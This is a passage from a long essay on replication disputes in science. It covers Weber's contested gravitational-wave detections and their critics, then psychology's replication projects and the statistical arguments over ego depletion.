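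None of these experiments copied Weber's exactly, so he could always point to a difference. Collins argues that the negative results therefore did not count straightforwardly as replications. The closest copy was in Munich, where Kafka and Schnupp said they had made their experiment "as similar to Weber's as possible". Weber claimed in 1974 that a pair of bars in Munich and Frascati, as heavy as his own, had recorded a significant number of coincidences. But *Detection of gravitational radiation*, a review of the searches, counted five groups that had looked for coincidences between two bars, and only Weber claimed an excess. The Munich group's final result, which Kafka and Schnupp published in 1978, was negative.

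### Calibration pulses and the choice of algorithm

Physicists had no known gravitational wave to test a bar on, so they had to jolt it some other way. Weber's group put a metal plate near one end of the aluminium cylinder and applied short bursts of alternating voltage, which pulled on the metal of the bar. The pull depends on the square of the electric field, so a voltage alternating at 830 hertz drove the bar at its resonant frequency of 1,660 hertz.

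They estimated that a pulse with energy kT would register as a coincidence about 20% of the time, compared with 5% for kT/10 and 1% for kT/60. Weber was reporting about seven real coincidences a day. If those figures were right, either 35 pulses of energy kT or 700 of energy kT/60 were reaching the bars every day. That made the energy problem worse, and a group with a more efficient method should have detected many of them.

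The low efficiency came largely from the way Weber processed the signal. Suppose the bar is already vibrating with energy A², and a jolt that would give a still bar energy a² arrives at a phase θ in its swing. The new energy is

A² + a² + 2Aa cos θ.

Weber's method, known as the non-linear algorithm, looked for rapid changes in the bar's energy. If the bar is already vibrating with energy kT, a jolt that would give a bar at rest kT/60 can cause anything from a gain of about 0.27 kT to a loss of about 0.24 kT, depending on the phase. The change is only about 0.02 kT if the jolt arrives a quarter of a cycle out of step. Weber's algorithm could therefore turn a small jolt into a large signal, but it missed many others. The critics' linear algorithm tracked the phase as well as the size of the vibration. It predicted each reading from the one before and measured the difference, which is the same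 size at every phase.

Weber accepted that the linear algorithm was better at finding the short pulses most physicists expected. But in long stretches of his data, the non-linear algorithm gave an excess of more than four standard deviations and the linear one gave almost nothing. He concluded that the real pulses must be longer than expected. He was using the disputed signal to decide which algorithm was right, which is an example of the experimenters' regress. He added that one jolt could push the non-linear signal over the threshold several times, creating several coincidences. Levine pointed out that noise would multiply in the same way, so the signal would stand out no better.

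The critics answered this argument by running Weber's algorithm on their own data, and they still saw no effect. They also searched specifically for long pulses. Kafka and Schnupp later tried both kinds of algorithm on the Munich data and also saw no effect. This was better evidence than another null result from a linear analysis, because the critics had used the method Weber asked for.

Franklin goes too far, though, when he says that Weber could not detect calibration pulses. Weber's 1973 figures show that he could detect some of them, but that his detector was poor. This was still a serious problem, because he was reporting more waves than anyone else.

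### A programming error and a four-hour gap

David Douglass of the University of Rochester had a copy of one of Weber's four-day tapes, and on 14 September 1973 he wrote to Weber about a mistake in the computer program. The journal issue with Weber's new results came out three days later. The program read the data in blocks of 1,000 intervals, each a tenth of a second long. If one bar's signal crossed the threshold in the first or last interval of a block, the program paired it with the other bar's next crossing, however much later it came, and counted a coincidence. In a letter published in Physics Today in December 1974 under the title *Detection of gravity waves challenged*, Garwin wrote that this one mistake had created nearly all the "real" coincidences on the tape.

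Weber's group had come close to catching the fault in the program. They checked the right places on the tape, but they were looking for faults in the recorders. Their 1973 paper considers whether faulty recorders might write false signals at the start or end of a data block, and says that the group searched for such effects and found none.

Weber corrected the program within a week and said that the tape still showed about eight events a day. He also said that two of the laboratories that checked it had made larger mistakes than his, and that everyone took fourteen months to reach reasonable agreement. In November 1975 he published a corrected histogram with an excess of 5.7 standard deviations. The error damaged trust in Weber's group, but he did not withdraw his claim to have detected a signal.

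The other mistake involved clocks. In 1973 Weber told a meeting in Warsaw that he had found an excess of matching jolts, at 2.6 standard deviations, between a Maryland bar and Douglass's bar in Rochester. The excess appeared at a delay of 1.2 seconds, which matched a known difference between the clocks. At a conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1974, Douglass revealed that one recording used Eastern Daylight Time and the other Greenwich Mean Time, so the jolts Weber had matched were four hours apart.

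Weber had accidentally run a negative control on his whole procedure, and it failed, showing an excess of 2.6 standard deviations where none was expected. But an excess at least that large turns up by chance about once in 200 tries, so this one case doesn't prove that the procedure created false signals. Weber said he had never claimed the excess as a positive result, and that the corrected data gave a larger one.

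Levine showed how such an excess could arise without any fault in the equipment. He generated two streams of random numbers and divided them into 40 segments. For each segment he tried three thresholds on each stream and kept whichever of the nine combinations gave the most coincidences. The total came to 258 more than the 1,811 expected by chance, an excess of six standard deviations from pure noise. Choosing the best combination had to add only about one standard deviation per segment. Over 40 segments, those gains add up to 40 times one segment's standard deviation, while the random scatter of the total is only about 6.3 times as large, the square root of 40.

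Garwin offered this as an extreme example and did not prove that Weber had done it. Weber denied it, and in 1976 he published results for a wide range of thresholds. The excess stayed at three standard deviations or more while the number of chance coincidences varied from 62 to 1,069. Franklin found that nobody tried to rebut this direct answer to the accusation.

Levine and Garwin had another argument that did not depend on anyone's honesty or care. Weber's electronics passed a band of frequencies only 1.6 cycles per second wide, and a filter that narrow spreads a sudden jolt over several tenths of a second. Real jolts should therefore have produced a broad hump in the time-delay histogram, and Levine got such a hump when he simulated the equipment. Weber's published excess filled a single bar, a tenth of a second wide. Weber said he had answered this point in a conference paper, but it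 was a serious problem for him because it followed from his own description of his apparatus.

### Garwin's attack

Garwin presented his case at the Cambridge conference on 10 June 1974. Douglass told Inside Science that he and Weber were sitting in the front row. Garwin said he would sit down if either man stood up and admitted the mistake. Neither did, so he gave the talk. In a letter to Physics Today that December, Garwin wrote that the Maryland group had published "no credible evidence at all".

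Collins (1981), in *Son of Seven Sexes*, treats Garwin's statements as the turning point. He argues that until then, anyone who found nothing could attribute it to a lack of skill. Garwin was the first to say in print, without qualification, that Weber was wrong. Others soon spoke as bluntly, and by 1975 almost everyone agreed. Trimble records that the National Science Foundation cut Weber's funding to $50,000 a year at about that time.

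### Did the evidence settle it?

Collins thinks that even accepting the calibration pulses was a choice. In *Changing Order* (1985), he points out that Weber could have defended his case for longer by refusing to treat an electric pulse as a substitute for a gravitational wave. Weber could also have rejected calibrations that used gravity itself. One of his students, Joel Sinsky, had shaken a bar with the changing gravitational pull of a nearby mass, and others used rotating dumb-bells, but a sceptic can say that a nearby mass pulls on the bar without sending it a wave.

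In the notes to his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Franklin grants that gravitational-wave detectors are unusual, because in most experiments the substitute signal is clearly adequate. Accepting electrostatic pulses as the substitute was a choice, as Collins says, but both sides had already made it. Weber had published efficiencies for his own detectors using the pulses, and he dismissed the IBM bars as insensitive. Without some accepted way to jolt a bar by a known amount, he would have had much less basis for saying how sensitive any detector was, including his own.

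Franklin bases his own case on the evidence as a whole. In the main entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that the critics exchanged data and programs, tried Weber's algorithm as well as their own, and showed that their detectors responded to known pulses. Weber's analysis had several serious faults. There is no formal rule for how many mistakes are too many, but Franklin thinks the physicists made a reasoned judgement.

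Collins replied that Franklin had misread him, and denied having argued that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. The two therefore disagree less than their long quarrel suggests. Collins says the evidence did not compel anyone to reject Weber, and Franklin says it gave them good reason to. These claims are compatible, and *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) takes this middle position, calling the dispute both social and evidential. After the clock mistake, even a physicist who could not check Weber's tapes personally had reason to trust him less, so judging Weber's reliability could also be a way of judging his evidence.

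Franklin better explains why physicists were right to stop believing Weber. The tests with Weber's own algorithm and the missing hump in his histogram would have counted against him no matter how politely they were presented. Collins better explains the timing, and why the argument stopped while Weber still had replies to make. Collins also interviewed the participants, as noted in an essay on the blog Shells and Pebbles that sides with Franklin. Even in 2011, Collins wrote that nobody had "decisively proved" the common belief that Weber manipulated his statistics after the fact.

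### Blind injections and the detections of 2015 and 2017

Later physicists kept Weber's time delays, which Trimble says they agree he got right, but replaced his bars with laser interferometers. Each detector in LIGO, the American observatory, sends laser light down two four-kilometre arms and compares their lengths. It can register a change of about one ten-thousandth of a proton's diameter.

They also introduced blind injections. A few people secretly move the detector's mirrors as a gravitational wave would, and everyone else analyses the data without knowing whether the signal is real. This is a positive control for the researchers as well as the machine. It tests whether they would find a faint signal and judge it correctly, and they can't adjust their methods to suit an answer they don't know.

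Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, describes his study of two such exercises, the Equinox Event and Big Dog. He found that even in these exercises the analysts could not settle the matter from the data alone. They relied on assumptions that no calculation could prove, and had to agree on what the result meant. Because the signal is artificial, a blind injection can show that a team would recognise the kind of wave that theory predicts, but not that nature produces such waves.

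On 14 September 2015 LIGO's two detectors recorded a wave from a pair of merging black holes. Collins, who followed the scientists' emails, heard within hours and assumed it was a false alarm. Three days later he had concluded it was real. He admits to "wallowing in realism" along with the physicists he had studied for more than forty years.

Collins originally thought he was showing that physical reality is a social construction, but by 1981 he had decided that nobody could prove this. He settled on what he calls methodological relativism, which holds that a sociologist explaining why scientists believe something should not answer "because it is true", since that ends the inquiry before it has explained anything. He kept this method after the 2015 detection of gravitational waves, and still wanted to explain why nobody in the mainstream doubted that detection when they had rejected about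 half a dozen earlier claims. Part of his answer is that researchers can now judge a gravitational-wave experiment by whether it gets the expected result, much as they can judge a laser by whether it vaporises concrete.

The Shells and Pebbles essay calls the detection a serious blow to Collins's approach, because physicists accepted it without a controversy for social factors to resolve. But the essay also suggests that Collins has a good reply: physicists had reached the important agreement before the wave arrived, when they settled on interferometers and on how to check the data. This reply is plausible and fits the contrast with 1969, when Weber's colleagues had to judge the wave and the detector together.

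The strongest independent check came on 17 August 2017, when LIGO and Virgo, its European counterpart, detected a wave from two merging neutron stars. About two seconds later, a satellite detected a burst of gamma rays. Within a day, astronomers found a new point of light in a galaxy in the part of the sky the wave had come from. Their telescopes shared no mirrors, lasers or software with the interferometers.

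In 1996 Weber and a colleague, Bronislav Radak, had reported a similar match, between gamma-ray bursts and jolts in Weber's bars. Collins (2017) recalls in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* that when he asked scientists in the field about the paper, he discovered that only he had read it. A reader in 1996 would have had to trust Weber's bars to believe the match, whereas astronomers in 2017 could point a telescope at the galaxy and see the light.

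## Psychology: what counts as a successful replication

Weber could dismiss other groups' null results because nobody had copied his experiment exactly. Psychologists faced a similar problem when they began repeating published experiments in large numbers. Their instrument was the replication study, which tests a published claim again with new data. When a replication found no effect, defenders of the original could say that it had changed something important. The two sides also disagreed about what counted as success, because the same result can succeed by one criterion and fail by another.

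### The 2015 project and its five criteria

The Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers led by the psychologist Brian Nosek, reported 100 replications in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015). The original studies came from the 2008 issues of three leading journals. Coordinators released a limited number of articles at a time, and teams chose ones that suited their interests and skills. A team usually repeated the last experiment in an article and chose one result in advance to test. It asked the original authors for materials and comments, and registered its plan publicly before collecting data. The replications had an average power of 92%, which is the chance of detecting an effect as large as the original study had reported.

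The group knew of no single standard for success, so it used five:

- Is the replication statistically significant, in the same direction as the original? A result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Of the 97 originals that had reported an effect, 35 passed (36%). About 89 should have passed if every effect had been real and as large as reported.
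- Does the replication's 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with its data, include the original effect? This gave 47%.
- How large is the new effect compared with the old one? On the correlation scale r, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the average fell from 0.403 to 0.197. The effect was smaller in 82 of the 99 replications that allowed a comparison.
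- Is the effect significant when the original and the replication are combined? This gave 68%.
- Did the team that ran the replication think it had succeeded? This gave 39%.

The group pointed out problems with most of these criteria. The significance test has a sharp cut-off, so a replication can fail by a tiny margin. The interval test passes an imprecise replication that finds almost no effect, and it fails a precise one that confirms a smaller effect. Combining the data carries over any exaggeration in the original result, which matters because journals prefer positive results.

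### One replication, several verdicts

One of the hundred replications shows how much the verdict can depend on the criterion. Payne, Burkley and Stokes had studied how closely people's stated racial attitudes match their implicit ones, which psychologists infer from indirect tests. The match was weaker when the researchers asked people to keep bias out of their answers than when they asked for honest feelings. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur et al., 2020) lists the original effect as r = 0.35 with 70 participants, and the 2015 replication as r = 0.15 with 180.

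To compare the two, convert each r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n participants. The original gives z = 0.365 with a standard error of 0.122, and the replication gives z = 0.151 with a standard error of 0.075. The table applies four tests to these figures, with the intervals converted back to r.

| Test | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
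| Is the replication significant? | 0.151 / 0.075 = 2.01, just over the 1.96 required | Success |
| Is the original effect inside the replication's interval? | 0.35 is outside 0.00 to 0.29 | Failure |
| Is the replication effect inside the original's interval? | 0.15 is inside 0.12 to 0.54 | Success |
| Is the combined effect significant? | Combined r = 0.21, interval 0.08 to 0.32 | Success |

The replication of a study by Crosby, Monin and Richardson had the opposite results on the first two tests. The original effect was 0.25 and the replication found 0.18, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.40. The replication passed the interval test because that interval includes 0.25, but it failed the significance test because the interval also includes zero.

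None of these verdicts is a mistake. The significance test checks for any effect, while the interval tests check whether the two studies' estimates of its size are consistent. Payne's effect could be real but much smaller than the original study reported, and whether that counts as a success depends on the original claim.

### The 2016 exchange

Many readers took the 2015 results as proof of a crisis in psychology. *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* (Gilbert, King and colleagues, 2016) argued that the data were consistent with the opposite conclusion, because many replications of true effects would be expected to fail.

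Part of their case was about sampling error. Two faithful studies of the same real effect will get somewhat different results because they test different people. If one study has a standard error of s and the other of t, the chance that the first study's 95% interval includes the second study's result is

P( |Z| < 1.96 × s / √(s² + t²) ),

where Z follows the standard normal distribution. For two equally precise studies this is about 83%. Gilbert and colleagues put it at 95%, which is right only if the second study is infinitely large, so that t is zero. The slip didn't help them, since a lower figure means that more replications should fail by chance.

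They also argued that sampling error explained only part of the scatter, because many replications had changed the population or the procedure. To estimate the total scatter, they used Many Labs, an earlier project in which 36 laboratories each tried to repeat the same 16 studies. They treated each laboratory's result as an original finding and found that only 65.5% of the other laboratories' results fell inside its interval. By that benchmark, more than 34 of the 100 replications should have failed even if every original effect was real.

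They also used Many Labs to make an argument about low power. When its researchers pooled the data from all the laboratories, 85% of the original studies replicated. But if each laboratory's attempt had been judged on its own, as each replication was in the 2015 project, only 195 of 574 (34%) would have fallen within the original study's interval.

Gilbert and colleagues' most damaging charge was that changes to the original methods had biased the replications toward failure. One original study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, but the replicators asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. Another asked young children to find targets on a large screen, but the replicators gave older children the easier task of finding them on a small screen. Before each replication, the 2015 project had recorded whether the original authors endorsed the plan.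 Endorsed replications succeeded 59.7% of the time, and the others only 15.4%. The margin of error around 59.7% included the 65.5% benchmark, so they saw no evidence of a crisis.

Nosek and 43 colleagues replied in the same issue of *Science*. In *Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* (Anderson, Bahník and colleagues, 2016), they said that if sampling error were the only source of difference, 78.5% of replications should have passed the project's interval test, but 47.4% did. The true gap was a little wider, because the 78.5% applied only to the 73 studies for which they could calculate a standard error, and 41.1% of those passed.

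The two sides also used different interval tests. The 2015 project checked whether the original effect fell inside the replication's interval. Gilbert and colleagues checked whether the replication's effect fell inside the original's interval, and described the 47% as if it measured the same thing. Simonsohn (2016) pointed out in *Evaluating Replications* that each test ignores the sampling error in one of the two studies. The project's test will fail most true effects if the replications are large enough, because published effects tend to be exaggerated. The critics' test is too lenient. An original result that only just reached significance has an interval that almost touches zero, so even if the effect doesn't exist, about half of all replications will fall inside it.

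Lakens (2016), a psychologist, thought the project should never have used the interval test, because there was no reliable benchmark for its result. Lakens wrote that "We can't know" how many replications should have failed by chance.

The best argument in the reply was that the 2015 project's replications mostly differed from the originals in one direction. Random differences between laboratories should make some replication effects larger than the original and others smaller. In the Many Labs comparison, about half of the "failures" were larger. In the 2015 project, only 5% of replications had intervals wholly above the original effect, and 83% found a smaller effect. Random scatter can't explain this lopsided result, whatever the right benchmark is. Something was either inflating the original effects or weakening the replications.

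### Who decides whether a replication is faithful?

Anderson and colleagues answered the remaining charge, bias, by saying that the original authors had recommended or endorsed three of the six changes that Gilbert and colleagues complained about. They said that a fourth study, Payne's, had replicated successfully even though the replicators ran it in Italy. It had passed the significance test and Gilbert and colleagues' interval test, but failed the interval test that the 2015 project used.

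They also suggested that the gap between endorsed and unendorsed replications might have arisen because authors who privately doubted their own finding were less willing to endorse an attempt to repeat it. Of the authors who had not endorsed a plan, only 11 had voiced concerns, while 18 had not replied. The project's second measure of faithfulness, a rating of how similar each replication was to the original, had almost no relationship with success (r = 0.015).

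In *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, Gilbert, King and colleagues noted that the replicators had supplied those ratings themselves. The team that replicated the honeymoon study had rated its version "extremely similar" to the original. The original Crosby study showed Stanford students a video of other Stanford students discussing their university's admissions policy, and measured how long the viewers looked at a Black student while a white student made offensive remarks. In the replication, students in Amsterdam watched the same video, in English. The replicators called the two studies "virtually identical". They also ran a version in Massachusetts with the references to Stanford removed, which came closer to the original result, but the project counted only the Amsterdam version.

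Gilbert and colleagues thought that the original researchers were better judges because they knew the subject. The original researchers probably did know the subject, but neither they nor the replicators could judge neutrally, because both groups had their own work to defend.

This is the experimenters' regress in a new setting. A faithful replication recreates the conditions that matter, and researchers usually find out which ones matter by varying them and checking whether the effect survives. They can't do that if nobody can produce the effect reliably. When a replication failed, defenders of the finding could always blame the protocol, and sceptics could always reply that there was no effect to find. Some defenders of ego depletion, the claim that using self-control temporarily weakens it, also blamed the protocol. More replications of the same kind would not have ruled out either position.

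### Many Labs 5: testing the objection

Anderson and colleagues had ended their discussion of bias by suggesting that someone revise the unendorsed protocols until they won endorsement, then run them again. Ebersole and colleagues did this in Many Labs 5. They started with the 11 replications whose original authors had voiced concerns before data collection, only one of which had succeeded in 2015. If faulty design had caused many of the failures, these replications were among the best places to find evidence of it. They found enough laboratories to repeat ten of them.

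For each study, the teams prepared two protocols, one that followed the 2015 replication and one revised to address the objections. A journal editor sent the revised protocol for review to the original authors, or to other experts if the original authors were unavailable or unwilling, and the teams kept changing it until the editor accepted it. The teams then ran both protocols in several laboratories. In half of the studies, they could randomly assign participants to one of the two protocols.

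Rerunning the old protocol made the comparison much more useful. If both versions had succeeded, the likely cause of the 2015 failures would have been small samples, whereas if only the revised version had succeeded, the likely cause would have been poor design.

The ten original studies had a median of 76 participants, and the 2015 replications had a median of 85.5. The new tests had medians of 562.5 for the old protocol and 629.5 for the revised one, and 13,955 people took part at 59 sites. Every test had at least a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

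The median effect size (r) had been 0.37 in the original studies and 0.11 in the 2015 replications. It was now 0.04 with the old protocols and 0.05 with the revised ones. In the main analysis, expert revision raised r by an average of 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.04. A second analysis put the gain at 0.014. Even the top of its interval, 0.05, would close only a small part of the gap between the replications and the original studies.

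Four of the ten studies were among the six examples in Gilbert and colleagues' first comment, and a fifth was the Crosby study from their second. The table shows the effect (r) in each.

| Study, and some of the changes in the revised protocol | Original | 2015 replication | Old protocol again | Revised protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payne: Americans instead of Italians | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.16 |
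| Risen: students at elite universities instead of online workers | 0.19 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Shnabel: losing a flat-share instead of taking a honeymoon | 0.27 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| LoBue: younger children and a larger screen | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Crosby: a video explaining affirmative action first | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Two of the ten revised protocols gave significant results, while none of the old ones did. Shnabel's study was one of the two, and the only one of the ten in which the revised protocol clearly did better than the old one. The revision replaced the honeymoon with a story written for students and tested in a pilot study. The improvement fits what Gilbert and colleagues had said about this study, but one success in ten comparisons could be luck, and the new effect was still 67% smaller than the original. If the original effects had been accurate,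 about nine of the ten revised protocols should have given significant results.

Crosby's effect may well be real. None of the replications was significant alone, but all the data combined gave strong evidence for a small effect. The critics had blamed participants' unfamiliarity with affirmative action, but explaining it to them made no visible difference.

Many Labs 5 worked because the experts had to name the problems before seeing the results. The revised protocol incorporated the critics' judgement, so nobody had to decide who was the better judge of faithfulness to the original study. If the problems mattered, fixing them should have changed the results. For these ten studies, the claim that experts could have identified in advance why a replication would fail now looks weak. The gap between endorsed and unendorsed replications also seems to reflect shaky findings more than bad protocols,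 at least where the original authors had voiced concerns.

The experts may still have missed a condition that matters, or the world may have changed since 2008. Ebersole and colleagues accept that other reviewers might have given better advice. They also warn against concluding that expert review is useless. Review cannot produce an effect that does not exist, so replicating a false finding cannot show whether review improves a study. The 2015 protocols were also already careful, and review might do more for careless ones.

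The project also couldn't answer a complaint about sampling that Gilbert and colleagues made in their second response. They argued that the 2015 teams had chosen which studies to repeat from a narrow pool, perhaps favouring ones they expected to fail. Repeating ten of those studies with better protocols can't show what would have happened with a random sample of psychology studies.

### SCORE and the thirteen criteria

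A much larger project reported its results in *Nature* in April 2026 as part of SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA to study the credibility of social science. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in psychology, economics, education, business, political science and sociology. Independent reviewers assessed each replication plan in advance, as did at least one of the original authors if any agreed to take part. The median statistical power was 99.6%.

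Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) gave a significant result in the original direction. Some papers supplied several claims, and the figure is 49.3% if each paper counts equally. The median effect, also counting papers equally, fell from r = 0.25 to r = 0.10. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other, and that share fell from about 6% to 1%.

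The researchers then applied thirteen criteria for success, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. The table compares some of these rates with the 2015 results, using the per-paper rates for SCORE.

| Criterion | 2015 project | SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| Original effect inside the replication's interval | 47% | 28.6% |
| Replication effect inside the original's interval | not used | 38.6% |
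| Significant in the original direction | 36% | 49.3% |
| Replicators' own judgement | 39% | 51.2% |
| "Small telescopes" | not used | 69.3% |
| Original and replication combined | 68% | 74.8% |

The small-telescopes test counts a replication as a failure only if it shows that the effect is too small for the original study to have had a reasonable chance of detecting it, so an inconclusive replication passes. Simonsohn, who devised the test, argued in 2016 for reporting inconclusive results separately, and estimated that about 40 of the original 100 replications had succeeded, 30 had failed and 30 were inconclusive.

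SCORE did better than the 2015 project by the significance test and worse by the interval test. The two projects covered different fields and years, but SCORE's much larger replications probably explain part of the difference. Suppose an original study reports r = 0.25 when the true figure is 0.15. A replication with 100 people that finds exactly 0.15 has an interval from −0.05 to 0.34. The interval includes both zero and 0.25, so the result is not significant but is compatible with the original. If a replication with 1,000 people also finds 0.15, the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.21. It now excludes both values, so the result is significant but incompatible with the original.

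Few people now dispute that effects shrink in replications. In SCORE, about 80% of papers had a smaller effect the second time, close to the 83% of replications in the 2015 project. Some shrinkage is inevitable when replicators choose only positive results. In a study of 70 people, a correlation must reach about 0.24 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.15, every study that finds a significant positive result will exaggerate it by more than half. Gilbert and colleagues accepted that the replication effects were smaller but suggested that departures from the original methods might be responsible. Many Labs 5 counts against that explanation for the ten studies where it seemed most likely.

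Researchers have not reached similar agreement on a single replication rate. Tyner and colleagues say that no single measure of success is generally accepted, and they don't try to choose one. Their thirteen criteria measure different things, so averaging them would not help. An engineer who needs the exact size of an effect has reason to use an interval test, while a theorist who only predicted its direction may be satisfied with statistical significance. The rate also depends on which studies people choose to repeat. In the 2015 project, half of the effects in cognitive psychology were significant again, but only a quarter of those in social psychology were.

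The results can also depend on who analyses the data. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) describes another part of SCORE, in which at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, but only 34% of the reanalyses gave nearly the same effect size.

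Researchers also still argue about what makes a replication faithful. Tyner and colleagues cite an American study from 2009 that used President Obama to test a political theory. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on why Obama mattered in the original, which is a question about the theory. Expert review can get both sides to commit to an answer before they see the data, but it can't guarantee it's right.

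## Psychology: the dispute over ego depletion

Ego depletion is the claim that using self-control temporarily leaves a person with less of it. Roy Baumeister, an American social psychologist, introduced the idea with his colleagues in 1998 and likened self-control to a limited supply of energy. In a typical experiment, one group begins with a task that demands self-control and another begins with an easier version. Both groups then do a second task that demands self-control. If the theory is right, the first group should do worse on the second task.

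Hundreds of published experiments supported the theory of ego depletion, but by the mid-2010s some psychologists suspected that the effect did not exist. Researchers first argued about how to combine the results of the old experiments. When that did not settle the dispute, they argued about whether the tasks in the new experiments had depleted participants' self-control.

### Adding up 198 tests

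*Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control* (2010), a meta-analysis by Martin Hagger and colleagues, averaged the results of published experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. It covered 198 tests on 10,782 people and found an effect of d = 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.57 to 0.67. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.62 means that about 73% of the control group did better than the average depleted person.

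An experiment with 25 people in each group, about the usual size in ego depletion research, needs an observed d of about 0.57 to be significant, so leaving out nonsignificant results would inflate the average even if there were no effect. Hagger and colleagues considered this possibility and calculated that it would take 50,445 unpublished experiments averaging zero to cancel their result. They thought it very unlikely that so many existed. But if the true effect is zero and journals select the positive results, the unpublished experiments should average less than zero, so far fewer would be enough.

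Carter and McCullough (2014), in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*, reanalysed the same 198 tests. They had failed to produce the effect themselves and had turned to the meta-analysis for help designing a better experiment. They noticed that 151 of the tests were statistically significant. Given the studies' average power, only about 109 to 125 should have been, even if the effect was as large as reported.

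They also drew a funnel plot, which sets each study's effect against its standard error. Large studies should cluster near the true effect and small ones should scatter evenly on either side, giving the plot a funnel shape. If small studies that found little or no effect are missing, one side of the funnel's wide end is empty, and small studies appear to find larger effects than large ones.

There are several ways to correct for this. A method called trim and fill estimates how many studies are missing and adds invented ones until the funnel is symmetrical. Regression methods instead fit a line through the studies:

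d = b₀ + b₁ × SE,

where SE is a study's standard error and each study has a weight of 1/SE². A study of infinite size would have a standard error of zero, so b₀ is the effect the line predicts for a perfectly precise study. This is the precision-effect test, or PET. A variant called PEESE uses SE² in place of SE. Simulations had shown that PET comes out too low when there is a real effect, so the usual rule is to run PET first and switch to PEESE only if PET's b₀ differs significantly from zero.

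The same 198 tests gave four quite different answers:

| Correction | Estimated d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.66 |
| Trim and fill | 0.48 | 0.44 to 0.51 |
| PEESE | 0.25 | 0.18 to 0.32 |
| PET | −0.10 | −0.23 to 0.02 |

PET's estimate did not differ significantly from zero, so the rule selected it, and Carter and McCullough concluded that the effect might not exist.

The two regression lines, PET and PEESE, give similar estimates for studies of the size researchers had actually run. For an experiment with 25 people per group, PET predicts a d of 0.67 and PEESE 0.63. With 200 per group they predict 0.17 and 0.30, and the gap widens to 0.35 for a study of infinite size. The estimates therefore differ mostly for large studies, where the literature had little data.

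Carter and McCullough had one good example of the method working. The American drug regulator keeps records of antidepressant trials whether or not anyone publishes them. All 74 registered trials together gave an effect of 0.31, while the published ones alone gave 0.41. When other researchers applied the PET-PEESE rule to the published trials, it gave 0.29. The full record provided something like ground truth for this test, but drug trials resemble each other more than willpower experiments do.

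### Why each side could reject the other's correction

Hagger and Chatzisarantis repeated the analysis and got similar numbers. In *It is premature to regard the ego-depletion effect as “Too Incredible”* (2014), they accepted that small studies reported larger effects but disputed the reason. If one way of measuring self-control is unusually sensitive but expensive, researchers who use it will test fewer people and find larger effects. The funnel plot will then be lopsided even though nobody has withheld any results.

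Carter and McCullough looked for this by dividing the tests into four groups according to the second task. The group in which people made choices did have large samples and small effects. But the slope remained within every group, and none of the PET estimates differed significantly from zero. This weakens the objection but doesn't refute it, because some of the estimates were very imprecise. The interval for social tasks, for example, ran from −0.10 to 0.47.

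Hagger and Chatzisarantis also asked where the negative results were. If the true effect were zero, some experiments should by chance have found that exerting self-control improved it afterwards, and such findings should have been surprising enough to publish. But selection can hide these results. Researchers may drop participants whose data don't fit, or report only the measure that worked, and so turn a null result into a positive one. Carter and McCullough cite a simulation in which the true effect was zero. Publication bias alone produced an average d of 0.35, and adding such practices raised it to 0.48.

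Carter, Kofler and colleagues then looked for unpublished studies. Their 2015 paper, *A series of meta-analytic tests of the depletion effect*, assembled 118 effects, 50 of them unpublished. The uncorrected average was 0.43, but after PET-PEESE correction the effect was not significant for seven of the eight kinds of outcome task.

Cunningham and Baumeister (2016), in *How to Make Nothing Out of Something*, criticised both the sample and the statistics. Carter's team had found 620 experiments but used only 116. Of the 50 unpublished effects, 32 came from the theses of just ten students, whose work Cunningham and Baumeister thought likely to be careless. The developers of PET-PEESE had tested it on sets of 20 and 80 studies, but seven of the eight sets in Carter's analysis had fewer than 20. For performance on standardised tests, the correction doubled the estimate from 0.30 to 0.60, although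 correcting for bias would normally lower it.

Their best argument was that about three-quarters of the unpublished studies, which journals had not filtered, found a difference in the predicted direction. That is hard to reconcile with an effect of exactly zero, unless researchers share their failed studies more selectively than they admit. It is much weaker evidence for an effect as large as 0.43.

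Cunningham and Baumeister also pointed out that the effect remained after correction with trim and fill, at 0.24. The psychologist Junhua Dang also preferred trim and fill in *An updated meta-analysis of the ego depletion effect*, and avoided PET-PEESE for individual tasks because there were too few studies of each. Both sides had technical reasons for their choices, but nobody could check which correction was more accurate because the true size of the effect was unknown.

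### Testing the corrections on simulated studies

In *Correcting for Bias in Psychology* (2019), Evan Carter, Felix Schönbrodt, Will Gervais and Joseph Hilgard tested the competing correction methods on artificial sets of studies. They chose the true effect themselves, then checked which methods recovered it. They varied the amount of publication bias, the use of questionable research practices and how much the true effect differed from one study to another. They took the sample sizes from real psychology research.

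No method did best in all conditions. R-bloggers' *Correcting bias in meta-analyses*, a summary by one of the team, explains that an uncorrected meta-analysis worked best when there was no publication bias. When there was bias and the true effect was zero, uncorrected meta-analysis and trim and fill both gave false positives almost every time.

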